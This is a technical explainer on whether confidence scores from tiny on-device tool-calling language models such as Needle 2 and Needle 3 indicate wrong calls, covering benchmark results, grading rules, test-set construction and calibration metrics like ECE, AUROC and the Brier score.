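# Confidence Scores in Tiny Language Models for Tool Calls and Structured Outputs, and Whether a Low Score Means a Wrong Answer

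## Tiny models, tool calls and the confidence field

A tool call is language-model output that names a function and gives its arguments, for software to execute. It is one kind of structured output, which must fit a declared format, such as a record with typed fields. Models small enough to run on a phone, a watch or a thermostat can now produce tool calls without a network connection. Some attach a confidence score to each output, a number from 0 to 1 meant to indicate how likely the output is to be right.

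The score matters most when it is low and the call looks fine. In August 2026, Henry Ndubuaku of the company Cactus Compute announced Needle 2, a 14-megabyte tool-calling model, on the forum Hacker News. One reader of the *Show HN* thread typed "turn on the tv" into the public demo and got back a correctly formatted call to the function `lock_door`, with "tv" as the door and a confidence of 0.0158. Software on a real device would have to run that call, ask the user about it, refuse, or pass the request to a larger model (escalation). The reader wondered whether a score near 0 marked the calls that were right. Another reader had asked for the lights, received a reasonable call with a confidence of exactly 0, and asked whether that meant the model was confident. Both guesses are reasonable for someone who sees only the number.

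### From a sentence to a function call

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary of Needle 3, the successor to Needle 2, has 8,192 tokens. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes each token's probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The surrounding software picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

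A language model turns text into probabilities through a hidden state, a list of numbers for each token position that the model's layers revise in turn. Needle 2 has 27 layers, and its hidden state has 512 numbers per position. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final version of this list, and a small extra network can also use the hidden state to estimate whether an output is right. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the fixed numbers used throughout this computation.

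Needle 2 has 45 million parameters, or weights, which would take up 90 megabytes at 16 bits each, the precision Cactus used for the rival models it tested. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, and all 45 million take up about 11 megabytes. The real file is somewhat larger, partly because some weights keep more precision. THOX, a hardware maker that repackages the model, reports 4 bits for the token table and an average of about 2.2 bits per weight. Such coarse rounding usually severely degrades a small model that was trained without it, so Cactus trains with the rounding in place from the beginning and reports no loss on its own tests.

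To use such a model, a developer first writes a tool schema, a machine-readable description of each function and its arguments. Cactus Compute's model card, *Needle 2*, includes a schema for a function called `set_lights`, which takes a `room` (text), an `on` value (true or false) and an optional `brightness` (a whole number from 0 to 100). Suppose the user says "dim the living room to 30". The engine, the program that runs the model, places the schema and the request in the model's input. It can include up to five tools in full. If the developer has declared more, a retrieval step compares the request with every schema and keeps the five closest, and the model cannot call the others on that turn.

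The engine then generates the call using grammar-constrained decoding. It compiles the schemas into a grammar, a formal description of every valid call, and at each step rules out tokens that would break the grammar. After `"on":` it allows only true or false, and after `"brightness":` only a whole number no greater than 100. When only one continuation is valid, the engine writes it without computing any token probabilities. The result is a call to `set_lights` with the arguments `{"room": "living room", "on": true, "brightness": 30}`.

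The model had a choice in only a few places: which function, which room, on or off, whether to include a brightness, and which number. The grammar would have accepted 3 or 100 as well as 30. It also accepts any text in a free-text field, which is why it allowed a door called "tv". A developer can prevent that by listing the permitted doors as fixed options, but the engine could still lock the front door when someone asks for the television. In the same thread, the demo proposed locking the front door when a reader typed only "HN".

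Without a grammar, small general models often fail before a confidence score matters, because they don't produce valid JSON, the text format that most tool calls use. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five open models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 100 prompts, using two ways of picking tokens for each model. Every prompt named the tool and gave all the values, so the models had to do little more than copy them into JSON. Only 5 of the 1,000 raw replies parsed. After a script removed code fences and surrounding text, the best model got 79% of the calls right. Across all five models, 658 failures remained. In 588 of them the script could not recover valid JSON, and only 3 were complete calls with a wrong value. A grammar prevents nearly all of the invalid JSON, but the remaining failures are harder to detect because they look just like correct calls.

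### Refusals

Needle refuses a request by returning an empty list of calls, `[]`, when no declared tool fits. In a Raspberry Pi trial described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *仅14MB！树莓派5纯CPU也能跑AI*, Needle 2 returned an empty result in 92 milliseconds for a question about the capital of France. That is an easy case because the question doesn't resemble a request to operate a light switch. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), a study of a working home-automation system, built harder cases for general models with 0.8 billion parameters or more. Some requests were for a device that only the study's other site owns, and others used plausible names for devices that do not exist. A made-up call is more serious in a house than on a screen because, as THOX point out, it sets real hardware moving.

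Refusals can be wrong too. One reader of the Hacker News thread gave Needle 2 a single tool that adds two numbers, asked it to calculate 1 + 1, and got the reply that no calculator was available. Ndubuaku suggested describing the tool more fully, which fixed that request, but "what is 5 + 7?" then failed in the same way. So someone also has to check an empty list of calls against what the user wanted.

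### Which models, and how often they are wrong

The term "small" covers a wide range of model sizes. KDnuggets' *5 Small Language Models for Agentic Tool Calling* covers models from 2.3 to 7 billion parameters, 50 to 160 times the size of Needle 2. The models that matter for cheap devices have fewer than about 2 billion. The larger ones are general models that can also chat. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which *Introducing LFM3* (2026) presented in October, needs about a gigabyte at 4 bits per weight, and the phone app in *Less Is More* (2026) ships the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a 614-megabyte file. The smaller ones include Liquid AI's LFM2.5 230M and Google's FunctionGemma 270M, which *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) places at the most aggressive end of the trend towards compact function-calling models.

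The Needle models are even smaller and do not support chat. The first, with 26 million parameters, came out in May 2026. According to Digital Today, Cactus made it by training a small network to reproduce the tool-calling behaviour of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Needle 2 followed in August. Needle 3 was out by 20 September, when the Japanese-language news account technews described it as already released in *8MB台で動く小型端末向け基盤モデル「Needle 3」が狙うもの* (2026). Needle 3 is a set of nested models. A developer can keep from 2 to 20 of its layers, which gives 29 to 121 million parameters and a file of 8 to 29 megabytes.

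Cactus Compute's launch page for Needle 2, *Cactus Needle*, gives detailed scores based on strict exact match, meaning an output passes only if the function names, the order of the calls and every argument value match the reference answer. The tests include Mobile Actions, a Google test of phone tasks; DroidCall, which covers Android functions; and Seal-Tools, which has long tool lists and mostly needs several calls per request.

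| Test | Requests | Needle 2 | FunctionGemma 270M | LFM2.5 230M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Actions | 961 | 63.7% | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| DroidCall | 200 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Seal-Tools, familiar domains | 700 | 32.6% | 16.3% | 26.9% |
| Seal-Tools, held-out domains | 654 | 28.7% | 15.6% | 17.0% |

Cactus ran these tests itself, with Needle at its shipping precision and the rivals at 16 bits. Needle's training covered only tool calling and extraction, while the rivals are general language models. Both points affect how the models compare, but they matter much less to the finding that every model in the table is often wrong. Needle 2 fails on more than a third of the phone tasks and on five in six of the DroidCall requests.

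Needle 2 also fails in different ways on the two tests. On Mobile Actions, it gets the function names right 98.3% of the time, so nearly all its errors are in the arguments or the order of the calls. On DroidCall, it gets the names right only 36.5% of the time and returns a call for just 47.5% of the requests. A confidence score that is good for detecting wrong arguments, such as an incorrect brightness level, may be no use for detecting when the model fails to return a call when it should.

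These numbers can't be assumed to hold for Needle 3. Its release page, Cactus Compute's *Needle 3*, charts accuracy without printing the scores. The page reports that Needle 3 outperforms models ten times its size on mobile tool calls and matches models two to three times its size on extraction. It does print the gain from fine-tuning (further training on examples from one product's own tools), which is 18 to 36 points on DroidCall, depending on how many layers the developer keeps. Cactus measured this gain while forcing the model to make a call every time, so the figure excludes mistaken refusals.

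### Reading the response

Needle answers every turn with one JSON object. For the living-room request the Needle 2 model card shows these fields:

| Field | Example | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | `call` | `respond` instead, when the model closes in plain text after a tool has run |
| `success`, `error`, `error_code` | `true`, `null`, `null` | Whether the engine finished the turn normally |
| `function_calls` | the `set_lights` call | The calls in order; empty for a refusal |
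| `reasoning` | "'dim' -> on true, brightness 30" | A short derivation of the arguments, which the model writes without the grammar |
| `confidence` | 0.94 | The score |
| `prefill_tps`, `decode_tps` | 4300, 850 | Tokens per second, for input and for output |
| `peak_ram_mb` | 28 | Memory in use at the peak |

The 0.94 is probably an illustration rather than a measurement. The same figure appears beside the same request on the Needle 3 page, and beside "turn off the kitchen lights" in *Whistle* (Mroz and Ndubuaku, 2026), the October post that introduced a speech recogniser that runs on Needle's engine.

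Needle 3's engine withholds most calls that score below 0.1. It moves them to a new field, `suppressed_calls`, and leaves `function_calls` empty. An empty `function_calls` list can therefore mean either that the model found nothing to call or that it produced a call and the engine withheld it. Code written for Needle 2 that treats every empty list as a refusal will handle the second case incorrectly.

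Three claims about a response are easy to confuse: that the output parses and fits the schema, that the engine ran without error, and that the call does what the user asked. Only the third is correctness. The grammar almost guarantees the first, but on the 3,641 requests of BFCL, a general function-calling benchmark far from Needle 2's training data, Cactus reports 93.4% well-formed output and does not explain the rest. The `success` and `error` fields cover the second, and would have the same values whether the call was good or terrible. When a reader of the Hacker News thread asked for the room to be "a little warmer", Needle 2 proposed setting the thermostat to 65 in cooling mode. That call parses and a thermostat would carry it out, but it would make the room colder.

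Outside tests show that well-formed outputs can still be wrong. THOX ran the unmodified Needle 2 on 12 requests for its own devices. All 12 outputs were well-formed and 7 were exactly right. The sample is tiny, but the result is in line with Cactus's own figures. *Needle 2 — Automaticity V9 (negative result)* reports a more extreme case, in which a developer fine-tuned the model on 4,900 examples and then tested it on 1,050 new requests. Every output fitted the schema, and overall exact match was 70.38%. On the requests that needed an action, however, exact match was 0.32%, which works out from the published rates to one right answer among 312. The tuned model had learned to refuse nearly everything, and its overall score was much higher because most of the test requests called for a refusal.

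The `confidence` field is the only one in the response meant to indicate whether the output is correct. Cactus calculates it from a small trained network and the token probabilities of the call. Only measurement can show whether correct outputs score higher than wrong ones, and whether outputs scored 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Cactus recommends fine-tuning for users whose requests confuse the base model, but fine-tuning does not update the network behind the score, so the fine-tuned Automaticity model returns `null` for `confidence`.

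## Deciding what counts as a correct call and building a test set

To test a confidence score, a developer needs a set of outputs, each with its score and a label marking it right or wrong. The engine supplies the scores, but someone has to choose the rule that determines the labels. The same scores can look accurate under one rule and badly overconfident under another.

### One request under six rules

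Suppose a model can call two tools from the Needle 2 model card, `set_lights` and `play_music`, and receives the request "dim the living room to 30 and play some jazz". The reference answer, which a person writes in advance, is a `set_lights` call with the arguments "living room", true and 30, followed by a `play_music` call with "jazz". Output A contains both calls in the opposite order and capitalizes the room as "Living Room". Output B matches the reference order and capitalization but sets the brightness to 3.

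| Rule | What has to hold | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | The output parses | Right | Right |
| Declared names | Every function name is in the schemas | Right | Right |
| Right functions | The names are those in the reference | Right | Right |
| Syntax-tree match | Names and arguments agree, in any call order | Right | Wrong |
| Ordered strict exact match | Names, call order and every value agree | Wrong | Wrong |
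| Effect of execution | The lights and speaker end up as the user asked | Right, if the light controller ignores capitals | Wrong |

Microsoft's *Evaluate Small Language Model Function Calling using the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (2026) gives short code to check whether the output is valid JSON, uses declared names, and equals the reference. The equality check compares parsed lists, so the order of the calls matters but the order of the arguments within a call doesn't.

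The syntax-tree rule comes from the BFCL benchmark, described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). The scorer breaks each call into its function name, argument names and values, and compares the parts, so spacing and punctuation between them don't affect the result. *UniACE* (2026) restates the rules for a language model acting as judge. Function names must match exactly, including capitals, and the number of calls must be the same, but the calls can be in any order and ordinary text values may differ in capitals. One incorrect call fails the whole output, a rule that *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) also applies. Some versions of BFCL also run the calls to see whether they work (*APIGen*, 2024).

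Suppose the engine gives ten outputs a confidence of about 0.9. Six match the reference exactly, three differ from it only in the ways output A does, and one has the wrong brightness. Under the syntax-tree rule, nine of the ten are right, so the score is well calibrated. Under ordered strict exact match, only six of the same ten outputs are right, and the score overstates accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the developer checks only function names, all ten are right, and the score is 10 points too low.

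When the label will be used to decide whether to run a call, a call should count as correct if running it would do what the user asked. Strict exact match is a convenient substitute because a program can apply it without judgement, and it suits comparisons between models. However, it rejects output A, which a household would accept. Order does matter for some requests. If someone asks to disarm the alarm and open the door, opening the door first sets off the siren. A developer therefore has to decide for each tool whether order counts.

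Under strict matching, inconsistent reference answers also make the grading inconsistent. *Thimble*, the model card of a 48-million-parameter rival to Needle 2, reports that 74% of the parameters in Seal-Tools follow mixed conventions for writing numbers, so the same kind of value can be a number in one answer and text in another. No confidence score can predict which convention the reference will follow. A softer matching rule avoids some of this inconsistency. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of calls made during conversations, gives text arguments partial credit based on how closely their meaning matches the reference. But calibration compares confidence scores with the share of outputs that are right, so a developer who uses partial credit still has to decide how much credit a call needs to count as right.

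### Checking the effect, and checking the checker

Judging a call by its effect seems closest to what the user cares about, but a check of the resulting state can reject correct calls and accept wrong ones. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 tasks that four tool-calling benchmarks had already scored. They disagreed with the official label on 92, including 40 of the 200 tasks from BFCL's fourth version. Some of the BFCL errors came from comparing a whole stored object when only a few of its fields mattered, or from a difference in punctuation. In a retail benchmark, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The task was marked as passed because the benchmark's expected result was an unchanged database.

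Label errors of this size would distort any test of a near-zero score. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong, at random and in both directions. Calls with a true 2% chance of being right would appear right about 21% of the time (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2), and calls with a true 95% chance would appear right only 77% of the time. A developer would conclude that the score was poor at both ends, even though the labels caused the discrepancy. Real label errors aren't random, and one-step device commands should be easier to label than BFCL's longer tasks, but reading the surprising cases by hand is still worthwhile before blaming the score.

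Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one judged benchmark 23 times with the same setup and got results from 57.9% to 76.8%. The spread came partly from the agent, which also ran again each time, and partly from the judge, which wrote new criteria for every run. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) restricts its judge much more. The judge first matches the tools by exact name, then checks only whether the arguments mean the same as those in a human-verified reference answer. It may accept an alias or a different number format, but not a date range in place of a single date.

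### Recording where a call fails

A single right-or-wrong label doesn't show what kind of error a model made. Shahriar and Mastoi tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and checked each reply in four stages: whether a script could recover JSON from it, whether the tool was right, whether all the expected arguments were there, and whether their values matched. Each row below covers 100 prompts. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

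| Model and decoding | JSON recovered | Right tool | All arguments | Right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling | 83 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, greedy | 82 | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sampling | 54 | 42 | 35 | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B, sampling | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, sampling | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Phi-1.5, sampling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

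With greedy decoding the last three models produced no recoverable JSON at all.

The larger Qwen model with greedy decoding shows why the stages matter for confidence. Every call the script could recover was fully right, so a score that did well on these labels would only be detecting bad formatting, which a JSON parser already does. Doing well here would be little evidence of how the score would do on an engine like Needle's, whose grammar prevents most formatting errors but not wrong tools or values. All 25 failures were in two tools. The model got all 20 weather prompts wrong because of formatting, but got every calculation, email and to-do prompt right. Shahriar and Mastoi record only the first error in each reply, so a reply with broken JSON and the wrong tool counts only as broken JSON.

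Their success rule also allowed extra arguments. Forbidding them lowered only two of the ten results, by one point each, but on a device, a single unrequested brightness value can make a call wrong. Cactus Compute specifies that Needle 2 should omit an optional field when nothing in the request supports a value, so a reference answer for Needle has to record which arguments should be absent.

### Refusals need their own table

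The fine-tuned Needle 2 from the Automaticity test, with its perfect schema record and 0.32% exact match on action requests, shows what happens when refusals and calls share one figure. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| | Model returned a call | Model returned `[]` |
|---|---|---|
| 312 requests that needed a tool | 6, of which 1 was right | 306, all wrong |
| 738 requests that no tool fitted | 0 | 738, all right |

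A program that always returned an empty list would have scored 70.29% on this test. The tuned model scored 70.38%, a difference of one request. On the same rows, the developer's existing model, Needle Point, scored 96.10% overall and 86.86% on action requests. The right tool was in the tuned model's input for every action request, so retrieval didn't cause the low score. *Needle 2 — Automaticity V9 (negative result)* also lists an argument accuracy of 74.95%. The tuned model made six calls, so it could reach that figure only if the measure gives credit for empty lists.

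The tuned model returned no confidence scores, but if it had given every output a score of 0.70, the scores would have been almost perfectly calibrated overall, since 70% of the outputs were right. Among the calls, however, only one in six was right. At run time the software can see whether it received a call or an empty list, but not which one the request needed. So the developer should evaluate the score separately for calls and for empty lists.

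A low overall figure can hide the same imbalance. On BFCL, Cactus Compute reports nearly equal averages for Apple's on-device model (61.7%) and LFM2.5 230M (60.8%). Apple's model passed 100% of the tests for making a call when a tool is relevant, but only 28.3% of the tests for making no call when none is. LFM2.5 passed 68.8% and 77.7%, respectively. The Apple model's main risk is making unwanted calls, so a confidence score for it has to be good at catching them.

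Refusals also differ in their causes. Xu and colleagues label a request by whether it needs a tool at all, whether the tool in question can do the job, and whether the request contains enough information for a valid call. A question about the capital of France needs no tool. "Turn on the tv" needs one, but can't be carried out if the only tool locks doors. "Dim the lights" lacks necessary information if the schema requires a room. Needle should return no call in each case, but the software should respond differently, since the user can supply a missing room but not a missing tool. Xu and colleagues also separate requests where any call is an error from those where only one plausible-looking tool is wrong and another may be right.

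### An unfinished run is not a refusal

Engines usually cap the number of tokens in a reply. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can reach the cap before it writes a call. If the test script turns a missing call into `[]`, it records the cut-off reply as a refusal and marks it correct whenever no tool fitted the request.

Existing scorers differ in how they treat replies without a complete tool call. BFCL's test for unwanted calls, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes it, checks only that the output contains no call, so a model that fails to respond can score well. Microsoft's code has the opposite problem. It gives zero on all three checks to any reply without a complete tool call between the model's special markers, so truncated replies and sensible refusals in plain words both count as failures.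 Shahriar and Mastoi had no refusal cases and capped replies at 150 tokens, so some of their JSON failures may be unfinished replies.

Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes a cleaner design in a hosted service. Each response includes a reason for stopping, with separate values for a tool call, a refusal and a reply that hit the token limit. The recommended fix for the last is to raise the limit or continue the reply. "Refusal" there means the model declined to answer, which is narrower than Needle's empty list, but the separation is just as useful. A test log for any engine should have a column for unfinished and failed runs. The developer should count these as failures of the system, but not as evidence of how well the model refuses.

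A test set for Needle 3 needs one more column, for the low-scoring calls that Cactus Compute's engine withholds and puts in `suppressed_calls`. If the test script reads only `function_calls`, it records those calls as refusals and loses the data that would show what a near-zero score means. The developer has to label each withheld call as if the engine had released it.

### Duplicates, leaks and twelve examples

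THOX tried to fine-tune Needle 2 for its own devices, but its dataset was full of duplicates. The 216 rows contained only 46 distinct pairs of request and answer, with up to 12 copies of a single pair. THOX first split the rows at random, and 31 of the 32 test rows had a copy in the training data. This meant the test measured memorization, so THOX discarded the results.

In the second attempt, THOX kept all copies of a pair on the same side of the split. That removed the leak and left 12 distinct test examples, 10 needing a call and 2 needing a refusal. The fine-tuned and base models each gave 7 exact answers and got both refusals right. The fine-tuned model chose the right tool 9 times, compared with 10 for the base model, and that one example lowered its score by 8.33 points. THOX rightly drew no conclusion from the change and kept shipping the original weights. An accuracy of 7 out of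 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 81%. A test of this size is even less useful for evaluating a confidence score, since it has only five wrong outputs for checking whether wrong outputs score low.

Near-copies also leak. "Dim the living room to 30" and "set the living room lights to 30" test much the same thing, and a developer who puts one in each half of the data will get an inflated result. Thimble's developer removed every training row that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question. This kind of filter catches copied wording but can miss a paraphrase. Small differences can be noise even on larger tests. According to the Thimble card, the model's half-point lead over Needle 2 on 700 Seal-Tools requests is within sampling noise.

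### Collecting a few hundred labelled calls

Public benchmarks are useful for choosing a model, but a confidence score that works on Android functions may not work on one company's thermostat. To check, a developer needs a test set of requests for the product's own tools. About 400 distinct requests is a reasonable start.

1. Freeze the setup: the model file, engine version, decoding settings and tool schemas. Keep the tools in the order the product will use, because changing it can change the accuracy.
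2. Collect requests from real use where users have agreed to it, and from people who haven't read the schemas. Microsoft also lists public data and requests generated by a language model as sources. Generated requests can fill gaps, but they tend to be tidier than speech.
3. Include requests that should produce no call, with examples of all three causes, and note how common they are in real use. A test with 70% refusals says little about a product where refusals are rare.
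4. Write the reference answers before running the model. List every acceptable value, such as "lounge" for "living room", say whether order matters, and mark the optional arguments that should be absent.
5. Run every request and store the complete response, including the confidence, any withheld calls, the error fields and whether the run finished.
6. Let a program accept the exact matches, then read every mismatch. Record separately whether the output parses, whether the functions are right, whether the arguments are right, and whether running the call would do what the user asked. Use the last as the label for confidence, and have a second person label a sample without seeing the first person's labels or the scores.
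7. Put paraphrases and copies into groups, and divide the groups evenly between a calibration set and a test set, with a similar mix of tools and refusals in each. Remove anything that also appears in the fine-tuning data.

The developer uses the calibration set to adjust the scores and choose a threshold, and runs the test set only after settling both. A developer who tries five thresholds on the test set and keeps the best one is using it as a second calibration set.

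Even 400 requests may contain too few low scores. If one output in ten scores below 0.1, the test half will have only about 20 of them. To get more, the developer can run a few thousand unlabelled requests, then label all the low-scoring outputs and a random sample of the rest, say one in four. Each labelled output from that second group must then count four times in any overall figure, or the model will look worse than it is.

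You can reuse the reference answers with a new model or engine, as long as the tools stay the same. The labels on the old outputs don't carry over, because the calls and their scores will be different.

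## Measuring whether a score tracks correctness

Once every output in the test set has a score and a right-or-wrong label, the developer can check the score's calibration and separation. Calibration means that scores match how often outputs are right, so about 70% of the outputs with a score of 0.7 are right. Separation is how well the score ranks right outputs above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. A developer needs calibration to read 0.03 as a 3% chance of being right, but only separation to send the tenth of requests with the lowest scores to a larger model.

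Developers usually have to measure both themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.

The standard formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A score is perfectly calibrated if

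P(right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one right output and one wrong output at random. The AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual rule that a tie counts as half:

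AUROC = P(right output scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores tie).

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the score separates right outputs from wrong ones perfectly. Below 0.5, wrong outputs tend to score higher than right ones.

Both definitions concern the one call the engine returned. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use "confidence" for a measure of one answer and "uncertainty" for the spread over all possible answers. If a model splits its probability between "lounge" and "living room", its uncertainty is high even though either call would work.

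A score can be well calibrated without ranking correct calls above wrong ones, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If a model gets 138 of 200 calls correct (69%), a program that attaches 0.69 to every call is perfectly calibrated. But every correct call ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the scores can't help a developer choose which calls to check. Another program might attach 0.02 to every correct call and 0.01 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 0.015 catches every error, but its scores are badly calibrated because every call scored 0.02 is correct.

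Milder versions of the second case occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but was poorly calibrated. Their confidence fell towards 0 where accuracy was low and rose sharply to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level.

### Two hundred calls in four bands

In an invented example with the same 69% accuracy, a developer runs 200 requests, gets a tool call each time, and sorts the calls into four bands by confidence score.

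| Mean score | Calls | Right | Share right | Gap between score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0.47 too low |
| 0.30 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.30 too low |
| 0.70 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.05 too low |
| 0.96 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 0.06 too high |

A reliability diagram is a plot of this table. The developer puts the mean score of each band on the horizontal axis and the share right on the vertical axis, then draws the diagonal on which the two are equal. Points below the diagonal are overconfident and points above it are underconfident. In this example the points rise from left to right, so higher scores go with higher accuracy, but the leftmost point is far above the line. The diagram doesn't show how many outputs are in each band, as Guo and colleagues point out, so it helps to print the counts beside the points.

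The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For each band, take the gap between the share right (a) and the mean score (s), ignore its sign, and weight it by the band's share of the outputs (n out of N):

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − s|

For the 200 calls this is 0.30 × 0.47 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.229. On average, the score differs from its band's accuracy by about 23 points, and the 0.03 band accounts for more than half of that gap.

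The ECE ignores the sign of the gap between score and accuracy, so a developer can't tell from it whether the scores are too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, the mean score minus the accuracy. Here, overconfidence is 0.497 − 0.69 = −0.193, so the scores are on average 19 percentage points too low.

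The ECE can also be small when one band is badly off. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model RoBERTa to decide whether two records describe the same thing. Their score is the probability of a match, so a value near 0 means a confident "no match", not doubt. On a set of product listings the ECE was only 0.019, but the worst band was off by 0.93. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so that band probably held very few pairs and barely affected the average. The largest gap in any band is called the maximum calibration error. For the 200 calls it is 0.47, in the band that matters most for interpreting a near-zero score.

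### A respectable AUROC with a coin flip at the bottom

To compute the AUROC from the bands, compare each of the 138 right calls with each of the 62 wrong ones, which makes 8,556 pairs. A right call in the 0.96 band outscores the 56 wrong calls in the lower bands and ties with the 6 in its own, so it earns 59 points. A right call in the 0.70 band earns 51, one in the 0.30 band earns 38, and one in the 0.03 band earns 15, all of it from ties. The total is

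54 × 59 + 30 × 51 + 24 × 38 + 30 × 15 = 6,078,

and 6,078 / 8,556 is about 0.71. This is a banded AUROC, which treats all the calls in a band as tied. With the individual scores the result could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.82, depending on how the calls rank within each band, so a developer who has the individual scores should use them.

An AUROC of 0.71 is well above chance, yet half of the calls in the lowest band are correct. Software that treated every score below 0.1 as an error would discard 30 correct calls to stop 30 wrong ones. The score still ranks calls well because the lowest band is less accurate than the other three, which average 77%. AUROC measures that ranking, not the accuracy of any particular band.

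The AUROC also doesn't depend on how often the model is right. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) list this among the metric's faults in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Suppose the same model faces harder requests and makes nine times as many errors in every band, with the same number of right calls. Overall accuracy falls to 20%, not far from what Needle 2 gets on DroidCall. The AUROC stays at 0.71, because every right call still outscores the same proportion of the wrong ones. But the 0.03 band now has 30 right calls out of 300, or 10%, down from 50% on the easier requests, and the 0.96 band has 54 out of 108, or 50%. A near-zero score is therefore a fairly reliable sign of an error on the hard requests but not on the easy ones.

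Even with a high published AUROC, a developer can't assume that a low-scoring call is wrong. To find out what a low score means, the developer has to collect low-scoring calls and count how many are right.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (score − outcome)²

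A lower Brier score is better. A right call with a score of 0.03 adds 0.94 to the sum, and a wrong call with that score adds less than 0.001. If every call has its band's mean score, the 200 calls have a Brier score of 0.273, compared with 0.214 for a constant score of 0.69. Replacing all the engine's scores with 0.69 would therefore improve the Brier score, even though the engine's scores carry useful information and the constant carries none.

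The reason is that the Brier score combines calibration and separation. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into three parts, which for the 200 calls come out as follows:

- Calibration adds 0.086. This is the average squared gap between each band's score and its accuracy.
- Uncertainty adds 0.214. This depends only on the overall accuracy (0.69 × 0.31), and no score can change it.
- Resolution subtracts 0.026. This is how far the accuracies of the bands differ from the overall 69%.

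The engine's scores lose 0.086 through bad calibration and gain only 0.026 from separating correct calls from wrong ones. The table compares these scores with those of the two extreme programs and with a corrected version that scores each call by its band's accuracy. The ECE in the last row uses ten equal-width bands, and all of that row's scores fall in one of them.

| Scores for the same 200 calls | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
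|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 for every call | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| The engine's four bands | 0.229 | 0.273 | 0.71 |
| Corrected: 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 for right calls, 0.01 for wrong ones | 0.673 | 0.663 | 1.00 |

As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that giving the true probabilities produces the best possible result. The ECE is not, since a program can bring it close to zero by predicting the overall accuracy for every call. But a developer who looked only at the Brier score would reject the last program in the table, which ranks every correct call above every wrong one and only needs its scores rescaled. It is best to report the Brier score along with the AUROC.

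### Risk and coverage at each threshold

A developer who plans to act only on calls above some threshold can measure the results of doing so directly. Coverage is the share of all requests on which the system acts. Risk, also called selective risk, is the share of those actions that are wrong:

coverage = calls at or above the threshold / all calls

risk = wrong calls at or above the threshold / calls at or above the threshold

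The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves from the lowest score to the highest. With four bands, it has four points.

| Bands acted on | Coverage | Risk | Wrong calls run | Right calls escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 31% | 62 | 0 |
| 0.30 and above | 70% | 23% | 32 | 30 |
| 0.70 and above | 50% | 16% | 16 | 54 |
| 0.96 only | 30% | 10% | 6 | 84 |

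Escalating 60 calls picked at random would leave the risk at 31%, and about 43 wrong calls would still run. Escalating the 60 calls in the 0.03 band leaves 32 wrong calls, so the score helps. Whether that is worth escalating 30 right calls depends on what escalation costs and how much harm a wrong call does.

The curve counts playing the wrong song and unlocking a door by mistake as the same error, and it doesn't show the last column of the table. It also ignores the numerical values of the scores, so a well-shaped curve is not evidence of calibration. Its left end is noisy because few calls remain there, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk where the system accepts fewer than 50 predictions.

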